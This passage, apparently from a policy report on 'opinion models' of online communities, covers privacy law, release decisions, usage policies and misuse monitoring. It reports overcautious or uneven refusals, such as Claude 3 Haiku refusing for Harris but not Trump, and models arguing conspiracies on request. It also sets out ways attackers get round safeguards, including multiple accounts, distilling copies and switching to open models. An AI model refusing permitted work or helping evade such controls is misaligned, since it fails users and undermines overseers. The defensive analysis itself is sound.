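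The GDPR forbids processing special categories of data, which include political opinions, unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these categories include data that reveal such information only indirectly. A party label that a researcher infers from the accounts someone follows therefore very likely counts, even though the person never stated a preference.

The exceptions to the ban on processing special categories of data include explicit consent, opinions that people have manifestly made public themselves, and scientific research under a law that provides safeguards. Someone who writes "I voted Green" on a public account has arguably made that opinion public, while someone who only follows several Green politicians has not, so whether this exception applies can depend on how a developer sorts people into communities. Developers often rely on "legitimate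 interest" as their legal basis for training AI models. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, has confirmed that they may. That basis alone does not lift the ban.

The GDPR gives researchers more freedom than other users of personal data. For example, it presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the data was first collected, and it lets researchers keep the data for longer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), adopted in April 2026 as a draft for consultation, explain how regulators interpret these provisions. Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the guidelines cover commercial as well as academic research, including work with AI and large datasets.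 The EDPB's factsheet *Scientific research* (2026) says the exemptions apply only if there are suitable safeguards and the work is genuinely scientific, which it judges by six factors. A university's public-opinion study is likely to qualify more easily than a consultancy's model of its client's voters.

The proposed reform would add conditions under which developers could process special categories of data, but the law firm Legance (2026) reported in May that negotiations on the GDPR part had stalled. In April the EDPB (2026) had set up a team to speed up its guidelines on anonymisation, which were still unfinished. Builders should plan for the existing rules unless a change has taken effect.

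Platforms also set rules. X's developer policy has long barred developers from inferring the political affiliation of individual users, though it allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data. In June 2025 X also banned the use of its posts to train or fine-tune "foundation or frontier" models. Repeating the CommunityLM procedure under those terms, by labelling users by party and fine-tuning a language model on their tweets, would conflict with the first rule and quite possibly the second. In 2025, Reddit's data terms gave developers no right to train AI models on posts without permission from the rights holder, normally the person who wrote them.

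Both companies revise their terms often, so a builder should check the current version, including its rules on profiling users, and save a copy on the day of collection. A reviewer cannot tell which rules He and colleagues followed from their statement that they respected "the platform's guidelines." A platform's permission is also not consent from its users, most of whom have never read its developer terms.

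### Consent, consultation and deletion

Asking everyone is realistic for a small project but very difficult for a large one. Few teams could contact the 301,429 people whom Ghaffari and colleagues profiled. A model built only on volunteers' posts may also be inaccurate. The models of He and colleagues failed to rank a community's likes and dislikes when they had fewer than half a million tweets from it. At 66 tweets each, a builder would need about 7,600 volunteers to collect that many, and volunteers may hold different views from the rest of the community.

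When the builder can't get consent from each person, they can still consult the community. That means telling the moderators what the model is for before collection starts, posting a notice that members can answer, and giving people a simple way to exclude their posts. Members should also see some of the model's output, since they are most likely to notice a caricature. Moderators can give permission to approach a forum, but they can't consent for everyone in it. For a group in hiding, a public notice may attract the people its members fear, so it is safer to start with a support organisation they trust. If that organisation advises against the project, the builder should drop the project or use only volunteers' posts.

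Deletion is harder after training. A builder can remove a person's posts from the dataset in minutes, but the posts still influence the model until someone retrains it. Deletion is harder still with the method of He and colleagues, which shares tweets between communities, so a single tweet can be used to train as many as 20 models. Anyone who uses this method needs a record of which models were trained on each post.

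Retraining is at least affordable for models of this size, and a team that uses adapters can replace them without changing the base model. The team could collect deletion requests and retrain on a fixed schedule, checking each time for posts that their authors have removed from the platform.

The GDPR lets researchers refuse a deletion request if deleting the data would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. This exception will seldom justify a refusal here, because a builder who reassures members that no single person's posts noticeably affect the model can't also claim that losing one person's posts would seriously impair the research.

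These duties should determine what the builder keeps. Reply maps and activity counts have no use once the communities are finalized. The key to the username codes lets the builder find a person's posts when they ask for deletion, but it would also let a thief find them. While the dataset exists, the builder should store the key on a separate system that few people can access. Once the builder no longer needs the posts for retraining or checking results, it should delete both the posts and the key.

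## Deciding what to release and who may use it

The builder of an opinion model can publish the paper, code, data and weights (the model's trained parameters) separately, or let people query the model without giving them a copy. A builder who starts with a small release can add to it later but cannot recall files that others have already copied.

### The parts of a release

| Part | Use to an honest researcher | Use to an attacker |
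|---|---|---|
| Paper | Judge the method and results | Learn that the method works, and roughly how |
| Code | Repeat the study, find mistakes | Skip weeks of programming, apply the method to another community |
| Data | Check who is in the sample, train other models | Look up the writers, train a newer and stronger model |
| Weights | Repeat the tests, look for copied posts or caricature | Test drafts and generate posts in private, without limit |
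| Answers through a website | Ask new questions without special hardware | Test drafts until somebody notices |
| Totals only | Check published comparisons | Learn general stances, which the community's posts mostly show already |

The two best-known teams made nearly opposite choices about releasing models and data. Jiang and colleagues' project page for CommunityLM links to their code, trained models and a public demo. Anyone can download one of the models, *republican-twitter-gpt2*, under a non-commercial licence, but there is no CommunityLM dataset on the same site. He and colleagues published their code and data and do not mention releasing their 20 trained models. Ghaffari and colleagues released code and configuration files.

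Withholding one part of a release helps only if the other parts can't be used to recreate it. Jiang et al. withheld the tweets, but their models repeat many of them word for word. Anyone with the code, the data and some computing time can retrain the models that He et al. apparently withheld. An attacker might even prefer to retrain from a newer model, because the originals are copies of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. He et al. call their method "highly portable" and expect it to work with larger models.

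### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the weights of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It released only a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Solaiman and colleagues list the misuses that worried OpenAI, including fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched that May from withholding the model to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

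Four research organisations could study the larger models in the meantime, under a contract, through a secure interface, or both. The standard contract limited partners to approved, non-commercial uses and barred them from passing the model on. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

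By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling published their own version of the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also worked on a replication, decided not to publish after talking to other researchers.

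When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models anyway. In OpenAI's earlier tests, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version.

The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay worked, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest propagandists, or they may have used it undetected. At the time, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. Solaiman and colleagues themselves expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources,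 not state-sponsored groups.

The most useful part of the precedent is the measurement between stages. A developer of opinion models could first release a model of two large political parties and check whether it predicts reactions better than existing tools, before deciding whether to release models of small or vulnerable communities. Parameter count would be a poor basis for ordering the stages, since a small model of a support group can do more harm than a large model of a governing party's voters.

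### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, and the host of his language model released it in full and restricted it only later. Kilcher had fine-tuned an open model called GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. Both the model and the posts were already public. *Automated Trolling*, a university case study, puts the dataset at over 134 million posts.

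Kilcher then used the model to run bots that posted on the same board as if they were people. The bots wrote more than 30,000 messages in a few days, according to The Gradient (2022). In June he published a video about the experiment, a website where anyone could try the model, the code to run it on a server, and the weights. He did not release the code for the bots, and he told researchers to contact him for the logs.

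The weights of Kilcher's model were on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer accepted the training but asked why Kilcher had let the model post unfiltered. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, replied that he disapproved of the experiment. But after an internal debate, his team had left the model up, provided that Kilcher warned clearly about its problems and visitors could not try it on the page. Delangue thought the model could help researchers study the weaknesses of existing benchmarks and forums like the one it was trained on.

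Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before the release, when the company's feature for gated release was not ready. Gated release gives a model or dataset only to applicants who meet stated conditions. An employee later said that the company should probably have asked him to wait. As criticism grew, the company rushed out the feature, and soon afterwards it disabled access altogether. Fortune (2022) reports over 1,000 downloads by the time the company acted, and The Gradient reports over 1,400 before the removal. At least one user had copied the files to other sites.

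Kilcher defended the release on grounds of marginal risk. He asked critics to name a concrete harm that people could not also cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. The Gradient answered that a trained model with server code saves work for someone who can program but knows little about AI. People can build hateful bots without Kilcher's model, but fewer might do so. A few days after release, it was also too early to treat the lack of a documented case of harm as evidence of safety.

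Kilcher also claimed a scientific benefit, because his model scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient points out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, so a small improvement could mean that the new model's answers were more random. Even if the finding was real, Kilcher didn't need to make the weights public. He could have published the score and sent the model to researchers who asked for it.

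Removing GPT-4chan limited that model's spread but did not stop other developers from using the method to build successors. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* repeats the idea with Qwen 2.5, a newer open model. Its developers grant access case by case, and only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose identity they can verify. *GPT4chan Series Release* presents two models, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 4chan boards other than /pol/.

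### Open totals and reviewed access to individuals

Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues planned the restrictions before release. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), they interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered surveys in the role of each participant. The simulated people matched about 69% of the participants' answers to a large social survey. The participants repeated only about 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so Park's team reports an accuracy of 85% (0.69/0.81).

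Such a simulation could answer questions that the real participant never agreed to answer. The team therefore proposed two levels of access. Any researcher could see combined results for a fixed set of tasks, but those who wanted individual answers to their own questions would first have to pass a review.

Totals can still reveal one person's rating if users can choose the groups freely. Suppose 20 people give an average rating of 3.10 on a five-point scale, and the same group without Maria averages 3.00. The ratings add up to 62 and 57, so Maria's rating is 5. Fixed tasks prevent such comparisons if the team chooses the groups in advance and makes them large enough.

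Park's scheme mainly protects individuals, and group results still show a propagandist what the group thinks. For community models, it matters more whether users can ask new questions. An attacker can't test a new rumour with a table of 20 communities' stances towards 30 people and groups. A builder could publish such a table and review applications from people who want to submit their own text to the model.

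### How licences, reviews, limits and logs fail

A use-restricted licence lets anyone download a model but forbids certain uses. For example, the licence of BLOOM, a large language model that an international research project released in 2022, prohibits harassment and harmful disinformation and requires users to pass on the same restrictions. CommunityLM's licence forbids only commercial use. A volunteer who used the model to plan harassment would not break that condition.

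Even a well-written licence is hard to enforce. The builder would have to find whoever misused the model, show that the model produced the text, and persuade a court that the licence applies. A foreign intelligence service can ignore the licence. It still influences companies and universities that have something to lose, and it gives hosting sites a clear reason to take down copies of the model.

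Application review adds a named person who has made a promise. But a reviewer sees only what the applicant submits, and the Russian operators who hired researchers through an invented "Social Research Center" could have submitted a convincing application. An honest recipient can also lose the files. If each of $n$ recipients leaks the weights with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

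$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each recipient carries a 1% risk of a security breach, the risk of at least one breach is about 4% with four recipients, the number of partners OpenAI had, and 63% with a hundred. Solaiman and colleagues describe this trade-off between security and the number of partners. They also found that every agreement took detailed negotiation, and they suggest vetting researchers once for several models, as some genetic databases do.

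A builder who keeps the weights and answers questions through a website can cut off a user later. The builder can also limit queries, but this may hinder researchers more than propagandists. To repeat the evaluation by He and colleagues, a researcher needs 1,000 answers for every combination of 30 targets, four phrases and 20 communities, repeated five times, for a total of 12 million answers. A propagandist who compares ten drafts in one community, with 1,000 answers each, needs only 10,000, so any limit strict enough to stop the propagandist would also stop the researcher. The builder can instead set a low limit for everyone and raise it for reviewed projects. Patient users can still get around the limits by spreading their questions over several accounts or training a copy of the model on the answers they collect.

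Audit logs record who asked what, but the builder can't keep them for model weights running on somebody else's computer. They are most useful after an incident, when the builder can check whether someone tested a similar message beforehand. Before an incident, they help only if somebody reads them. Logs also contain researchers' unpublished ideas, so the builder should say who can read them and when they will be deleted.

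### A test of marginal risk

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed assessing open models by their marginal risk, for one specific threat at a time. A builder of an opinion model can apply the same idea by answering these questions in order, separately for each part of the release:

1. Who might misuse this part, and for what? "Propaganda" is too vague, while "a local group wants to find a rumour that will split a forum" is specific enough to test.
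2. What would that person use instead? It may be a search of the forum, an ordinary chatbot or a few acquaintances who know the community.
3. How much better does this part work than the substitute, in a test that resembles the misuse?
4. Could the person rebuild it from public material, and with how much money, time and skill?
5. Would the proposed restriction really keep it from them, given leaks and existing copies?
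6. What would honest researchers and the community lose?

If the model does no better than the substitute on the third question, that threat gives little reason to restrict it. The builder should still ask the same questions about other threats, such as impersonation of members or leaks of their posts. If the answer to the third question is unknown, the builder should not treat it as zero. When members of the community would face serious danger if exposed, the builder should wait for a test before releasing the model.

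Suppose $N$ people would misuse the weights, and a share $r$ of them would rebuild the model if they couldn't download it. Let $h$ be the harm each does with the model and $h_0$ the harm each would do with the best substitute. A restriction that never leaks then prevents

$$\text{harm prevented} = N\,(1-r)\,(h-h_0)$$

In an invented example, 100 people would misuse a model, each causing 10 units of harm with it or 9 with a substitute. If 60% of them would rebuild the model, restricting it prevents 100 × 0.4 × 1 = 40 of the 1,000 units. If only 10% would rebuild it and the others could cause only 3 units each with a substitute, the restriction prevents 100 × 0.9 × 7 = 630 units. Kilcher's argument depends on $h-h_0$, the extra harm each person can cause with the model, being close to zero. His critics reply that $r$, the share who would rebuild it, is well below one.

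### What gating the 20 community models would prevent

If He and colleagues had offered the weights of their 20 models only to approved applicants, the local group that wants to split a forum could still read the forum, search its posts or ask a current chatbot to predict reactions. No published test compares how well the models and these substitutes work for choosing a rumour.

Fine-tuning looks essential in the team's own comparison, but it was compared with weak alternatives. The fine-tuned models ranked the communities with a correlation of about 0.5, against less than 0.1 for GPT-3 Ada and plain GPT-2, which had only a prompt. Neither of the prompted models had been trained to follow instructions, and the prompt described each community only by how often it agreed with Democrats and Republicans. A current model given a few hundred of the community's posts would be a much stronger alternative.

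Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to infer a Reddit user's stance towards an AI product without seeing the user's last message. In 77.6% of cases, its inference matched the label it gave after reading that message. This measures the model's agreement with itself, on a subject far from party politics, so it doesn't settle the comparison. It does suggest that restricting access to old weights leaves attackers with prompting as a usable alternative.

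Rebuilding the models would also be cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token the model reads. According to CommunityLM, 4.7 million tweets contain about 100 million tokens, or 21 per tweet. At that rate, ten passes through He's 41 million tweets come to about 8.6 billion tokens, so

$$6 \times (1.24\times10^{8}) \times (8.6\times10^{9}) \approx 6.4\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

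The team used an Nvidia A100 processor. Running at a third of its top speed, or about $10^{14}$ operations a second, it would train all 20 models in around 18 hours. If renting the processor costs two dollars an hour, the total is 36 dollars. Even if training on short tweets is a tenth as efficient, the total is only 360 dollars.

Access to the data could be a larger obstacle. Researchers often share Twitter collections as lists of tweet IDs because the platform restricts sharing the text. Anyone using such a list has to retrieve the tweets again, and can't retrieve deleted ones. In that case, the model's weights preserve information that the public dataset no longer provides, so restricting access to the weights protects more than it would if the full text were public. A reviewer should therefore check whether "data are public" refers to the text of the tweets or only to their IDs.

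The models' training tweets end in April 2020, so the models don't reflect later events or changes in the communities. An attacker today would gain more from running the published code on recent posts. Restricting access to the weights would mainly stop people who can't or won't run a training script, and would do almost nothing to stop an organised propaganda office.

Three arguments for gating remain. The first is delay, which is valuable if somebody uses the time, though an unexplained wait protects nobody once it ends. In the nine months before GPT-2's full release, researchers studied detection and bias. The builder of a community model could use a similar period to show its output to moderators and fix the problems they find.

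The cost of building a model is less of a barrier to misuse than it used to be. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training a model as capable as GPT-2 cost about 43,000 dollars in 2019 and about 73 in January 2026, falling by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that costs 50,000 dollars to train would cost 3,200 three years later. Fine-tuning an existing model is already cheap, so most of the remaining work is collecting posts and checking the result. Releasing cleaned data and a list of who belongs to which community removes that work, even if the weights are withheld.

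Accountability is the best of the three. Applicants who give their name and institution can lose access, a job or a reputation if they misuse the model, and someone who wants to harass a forum on impulse may not apply. This deterrent matters more for harassment than for state propaganda, since a few angry people with little skill can do serious damage to a small group. The builder also remains responsible for giving such people a finished tool, even if they could have found another.

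For these 20 models, restricting access to the weights alone would have prevented little. Withholding the list of which user belongs to which community, or publishing the code without the collected posts, would probably have protected members better. For a recent model of a hidden or vulnerable group, whose posts are hard to obtain, the same test supports strict limits on access to both the weights and the data.

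### What restriction costs

He and his colleagues ran into one drawback of restricted access themselves. They compared their models with GPT-3 Ada, which they could reach only through OpenAI's service and queried only once because of the price. OpenAI has since withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat that part of the study, even with the team's code. A builder who offers only a website creates the same problem unless they promise to keep a fixed version running or deposit the weights with an archive that can give reviewers access.

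Restricting access to a model also lets its builder choose who can criticize it. Under OpenAI's contract, partners needed its approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. A researcher who finds that a model caricatures a minority should not need the builder's permission to say so. Solaiman and colleagues point out the risk of conflicts of interest and the disadvantage to researchers with little money. An independent panel that publishes its criteria and reasons for refusal would reduce both problems, but a small research group may struggle to find one.

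Outsiders can find some problems in a model with very little access to it. One critic in the discussion of GPT-4chan tried the public demo four times with harmless tweets and got a racial slur in one response and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another. Four trials are too few to measure how often this happens, but they showed a problem that an outsider could not have checked from the paper alone.

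Limiting access to "verified researchers" excludes members of the community, who may want to know what outsiders can ask about them. A builder can let moderators or a trusted support organisation use the model through a supervised website without giving them the weights. Even this access needs care if the group is in danger, because someone hostile could get into a member's account.

Builders can often help defenders recognise a model's output by sharing labelled samples instead of the model's weights, provided the samples don't repeat private posts. Another argument against restricting a model is that defenders need the model itself for this, and Gokaslan and colleagues gave this as a reason for publishing their version of GPT-2. However, Solaiman and colleagues detected GPT-2's text more accurately with RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, than with a GPT-2 of similar capacity.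 They trained the detector on samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had begun publishing before it released the full model.

### Ethics statements, checklists and conference review

An ethics statement is easy to write and does not bind the researchers who write it, so in the three cases below, the decision about what to release matters more than the warning. Despite their own warning, He and colleagues published their code and data, while Zhang and colleagues released nothing built for persuasion beyond their audit code. Kilcher strongly advised in his documentation against deploying GPT-4chan in the real world without strict limits, but he had already deployed it on 4chan.

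*Thorny Roses* (2023), by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues, surveyed language technology researchers about dual use, meaning the harmful reuse of work made without harmful intent. Most respondents worried about dual use of their own research but did little about it. The paper proposes a checklist to add to the ethics forms that conferences already use. Its questions include whether someone could use the work for surveillance or to manipulate people.

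Checklist questions about misuse can reveal a risk that a team has overlooked, but the risk of manipulation is obvious for an opinion model, and almost any honest builder would tick "yes" and continue. The checklist would be more useful if it also required teams to state which parts they had withheld or changed because of that answer, and who had checked.

Conference reviewers could insist on a statement about misuse, but so far they seem to do so unevenly. The paper by Ghaffari and colleagues, which appeared at a large computing conference in November 2026, has a statement on the team's use of AI for proofreading but none on misuse. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required statements on social impact and had ethics reviewers examine flagged papers, but its chairs rejected only a handful of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

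Timing limits what reviewers can achieve, because authors have often posted a preprint and uploaded the code before reviewers read the paper. Reviewers also judge the text more closely than the files. Some builders never submit a paper. The Gradient reports that Kilcher first planned to write one about his experiment but dropped the idea and published on YouTube. A university ethics board or a funder can step in before data collection starts, and a host can ask questions at upload, when refusing the files still keeps the weights private.

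Nobody has good measurements of how often any of these procedures changes a release. A conference could measure this by giving the dual-use questions to a random half of authors when they register a paper, some weeks before the deadline, and comparing what the two halves publish. If both halves release the same code, data and weights, the questions have changed only the wording of the papers.

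## Limiting and detecting misuse once a model is in use

After a model's release, the company that runs it, the platforms where its text appears and the authorities can still limit misuse. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible measures by what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to spread its text, and an audience that believes the text. Defenders can intervene at any of these four stages. The report grew out of a workshop for 30 experts in October 2021. Its lead author is Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University, not Brett Goldstein, who published the GoLaxy files.

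| Stage | Examples from Goldstein and colleagues | Examples for an opinion model |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | More factual models, training data that makes output detectable, limits on data collection or AI hardware | Collecting fewer posts |
| Access | Stricter usage rules, new norms for releasing models | Reviewing applicants, refusing requests, banning accounts |
| Spreading content | Cooperation between platforms and AI companies, proof that a poster is a person, labels of origin | Looking for coordinated accounts in the community |
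| Belief | Media literacy, AI tools for readers | Correcting false claims where members will see them |

Goldstein and colleagues found no "silver bullet" and warn that some of these measures may be infeasible or cause harm. The platform cannot see someone testing drafts on an opinion model, because the testing happens after they get access to the model and before they post anything. Harassment doesn't depend on the last stage, because abuse hurts its target whether or not anyone believes it.

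Measures that correct or prevent false beliefs have some experimental support. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models discussed a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, models that argued for the theory substantially raised belief in it, but later corrections reversed the effect. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* (2026) describes a tool that "pre-bunks" election rumours by giving voters accurate information in real time. Both approaches require someone to notice the false claim and reach the people who may believe it, and in a small forum the moderators may be the only people who can do this.

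### What the providers forbid

OpenAI has the most detailed rules on politics. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, ban political campaigning, impersonation and classifying individuals by their behaviour or traits. Its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Customers may not use the company's models to decide which voter or audience should get which message. They also may not use the models to produce separate messages for different segments of the public, even if a person checks each message.

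Anthropic used to ban all campaign and lobbying content, but users complained that this blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. Since September 2025, the ban has covered only uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters and campaigns, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter and has no specific rule on political targeting, nor does the policy that Meta attached to its open-weight Llama 4 models in 2025 have one.

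| Company | Political targeting | Impersonation | Profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned for individuals and audiences | Banned, as are fake comments and testimonials | Bans inferring individuals' sensitive attributes |
| Anthropic | Banned for voters and campaigns | Bans fake content meant to influence political debate | Restricted, along with surveillance and tracking |
| Google | No specific rule, but bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Bans monitoring people without their consent |
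| Meta (Llama 4) | No specific rule, but bans disinformation | Banned without consent or legal right | Bans inferring sensitive personal data without a legal right |

The profiling rules protect individuals, not the groups that opinion models describe. OpenAI's ban on matching messages to audiences comes closer to addressing the misuse that model builders fear, but it covers only campaigns about candidates, parties and ballot measures. It does not cover a person who wants to set a forum against a religious minority. OpenAI's general ban on manipulating people does, but the company has to know or infer the person's purpose to enforce it.

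Some permitted uses are very close to forbidden ones. OpenAI lets campaigns summarise polls, analyse trends and brainstorm slogans that a person will deliver. A campaign might naturally go on to ask how a group would react to one of those slogans, and it is unclear whether the rules allow this.

Google's ban on impersonation refers to individuals, living or dead, so it does not cover an invented member of a community. Google also bans passing off generated text as solely human work, and that rule does cover an invented member. Meta has a similar rule, but it cannot check how people use the weights they download.

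Researchers may also break these rules without meaning harm. OpenAI can grant case-by-case exceptions, and Google allows some scientific and educational uses. Anyone who plans to test political messages on simulated voters with a commercial model should therefore get the provider's written permission.

### Requests to predict a reaction

A filter on harmful text can miss a request to rank existing posts by how convincing they are, because the answer may be just a number. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore propose adding a second layer to the guardrails that stop a model from writing harmful messages. This layer would stop the model from simulating people's reactions to such messages. It would have to recognise harmful material in a request even when the user only wants a ranking. It would also hinder legitimate uses, such as a health office working out which rumour to correct first. The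 same paper also recommends simulated reactions for pilot tests and for choosing between interventions.

Some models already decline to predict opinions, though not in a way that fits this proposal. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models for the favourability of candidates in the 2024 American presidential election. Some would not give percentages, and a possible explanation given in the study is that their developers had added safeguards against misleading election forecasts. One of them, Claude 3 Haiku, refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. Such refusals withhold information that newspaper polls provide and do not address the ranking of harmful posts. Uneven refusals also bias research, because the results then cover only the models and candidates for which there were answers.

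A builder who runs an opinion model on a website can set a narrower rule than a general provider, because the builder knows which communities the model imitates. The builder could accept questions about a governing party's supporters but block requests to rank health rumours for a support group, or allow those requests only for a reviewed project. The builder should test the rule with both honest and harmful requests, and publish how often it blocks each kind.

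### How often models refuse

Current models rarely refuse to help with ordinary political persuasion. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) asked five leading models to help with one side of a political question and recorded how often they declined and how often they added caveats or opposing arguments without being asked.

| Model | Refused | Added opposing views |
|---|---|---|
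| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 30% |

Refusals count as faults in the study, and its training method cut them from 4% to none. This is reasonable, since people write one-sided speeches, letters and essays all the time. But it means refusals offer almost no protection against persuasion that is neither false nor openly deceptive, whatever the user intends to do with it.

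Models do much better at refusing plainly harmful requests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the steps of an influence operation, the figures fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet. An operation that depends on a steady supply of text will have many conversations with a model, so the longer test better indicates how much refusals would slow it down.

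Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a whole campaign with no human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place. Without the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and the more capable Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

Safeguards differ between companies. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, several leading models argued for conspiracy theories when told to, while GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Instructing a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. This instruction helps a provider that controls the prompt, but a propagandist with a private model will leave it out. The instruction also does little against messages that are true but selective, and a model that reproduces a community's opinions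 could help someone choose them.

A reviewer can measure how readily a model attempts persuasion without exposing anyone to propaganda, because the test scores the attempt and not its effect on an audience. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) classifies a model's replies as attempts to persuade, refusals, or answers that do not try to persuade, on topics ranging from harmless facts to conspiracies and clearly harmful acts. A builder could use the same method to test an opinion model before release. This would be useful because further training on a community's posts may weaken the original model's refusals.

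A refusal may also cover only one part of an operation. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* reported that ChatGPT had declined to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user, who was associated with Chinese law enforcement, had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. Those requests gave OpenAI's investigators evidence of a much larger effort than the refused request alone could have revealed.

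### Watching accounts

Providers look for misuse across many conversations because a single conversation may reveal little. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to flag possible violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review. Investigators can compare how accounts behave, connect them to posts on other platforms, and ban all the accounts involved.

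OpenAI once relied more on checking customers in advance. The history of its usage policies shows that it clarified a ban on tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts in February 2021. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and moved to monitoring instead. It still requires prior approval for national security work and for services that resell direct access to its models. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a programme that gives verified people access to advanced models for cyber defence. A provider could similarly verify customers who want to simulate reactions to harmful messages.

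Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, shows that account monitoring can uncover a lot of misuse, but that some users are persistent. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a custom program to produce false news in favour of the Awami League party. He generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories. Anthropic banned the accounts, but expected him to return and built detectors for his operation's behaviour.

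In another case, an Istanbul company used Claude to build a commercial platform that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target divisions over race, religion and royalty, and it managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Claude refused several requests and identified one document as material for political defamation, but the operators kept building until Anthropic removed the account. The platform sorted people by constituency and did not need a model of any community's posts, but it is one of the clearest publicly known attempts to target groups on a national scale. Anthropic found no evidence that the content had spread to real communities.

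Identity and location checks stop some people, but others can get around them with extra effort. Although Anthropic blocks access from Iran, three groups linked to Iranian state institutions registered anyway. Investigators identified them partly because the users kept naming their employers and roles in conversations with Claude. More careful operators would have left less evidence, so monitoring probably works less well against them than these cases suggest.

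A provider also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that operators may use different companies' models at different points in their work. Sharing evidence helps. In 2025, a report from Anthropic allowed OpenAI to link an operation Anthropic had disrupted to one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Goldstein and colleagues expected platforms to need shared evidence too, because a platform can seldom tell from a post alone which model wrote it.

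None of these controls works on open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because the developer has no account to ban. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor its customers, but they can switch to running the model on their own machines.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used a cost model to show why this matters. Let $c_h$ be the cost of a usable post from a monitored service, $m$ the extra cost that monitoring imposes through bans and precautions, and $c_o$ the cost with an open model. A propagandist who picks the cheaper option pays

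$$\min(c_h + m,\; c_o)$$

Monitoring can therefore add at most $c_o - c_h$ to the cost of a usable post. If a post costs 10 cents with the service and 12 cents with an open model (invented figures), even perfect monitoring adds only two cents. Musser concluded that monitoring has a sharply limited effect on costs when open models are available. He also found that even governments running many large operations would be unlikely to save money by training their own language models. That finding applies to models built specially for propaganda, at 2023 prices. Fine-tuning a small existing model on a community's posts costs far less.

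The calculation leaves out what investigators learn. An operator who uses a monitored service gives the provider a record that may expose the whole campaign, as happened with the Iranian groups. A builder who hosts an opinion model therefore has good reason to look at sequences of requests. If someone submits dozens of versions of the same accusation to a model of one small community, the builder should ask about their purpose before deciding whether to ban the account, because a social scientist testing question wordings may produce a similar pattern.

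### Finding coordinated accounts

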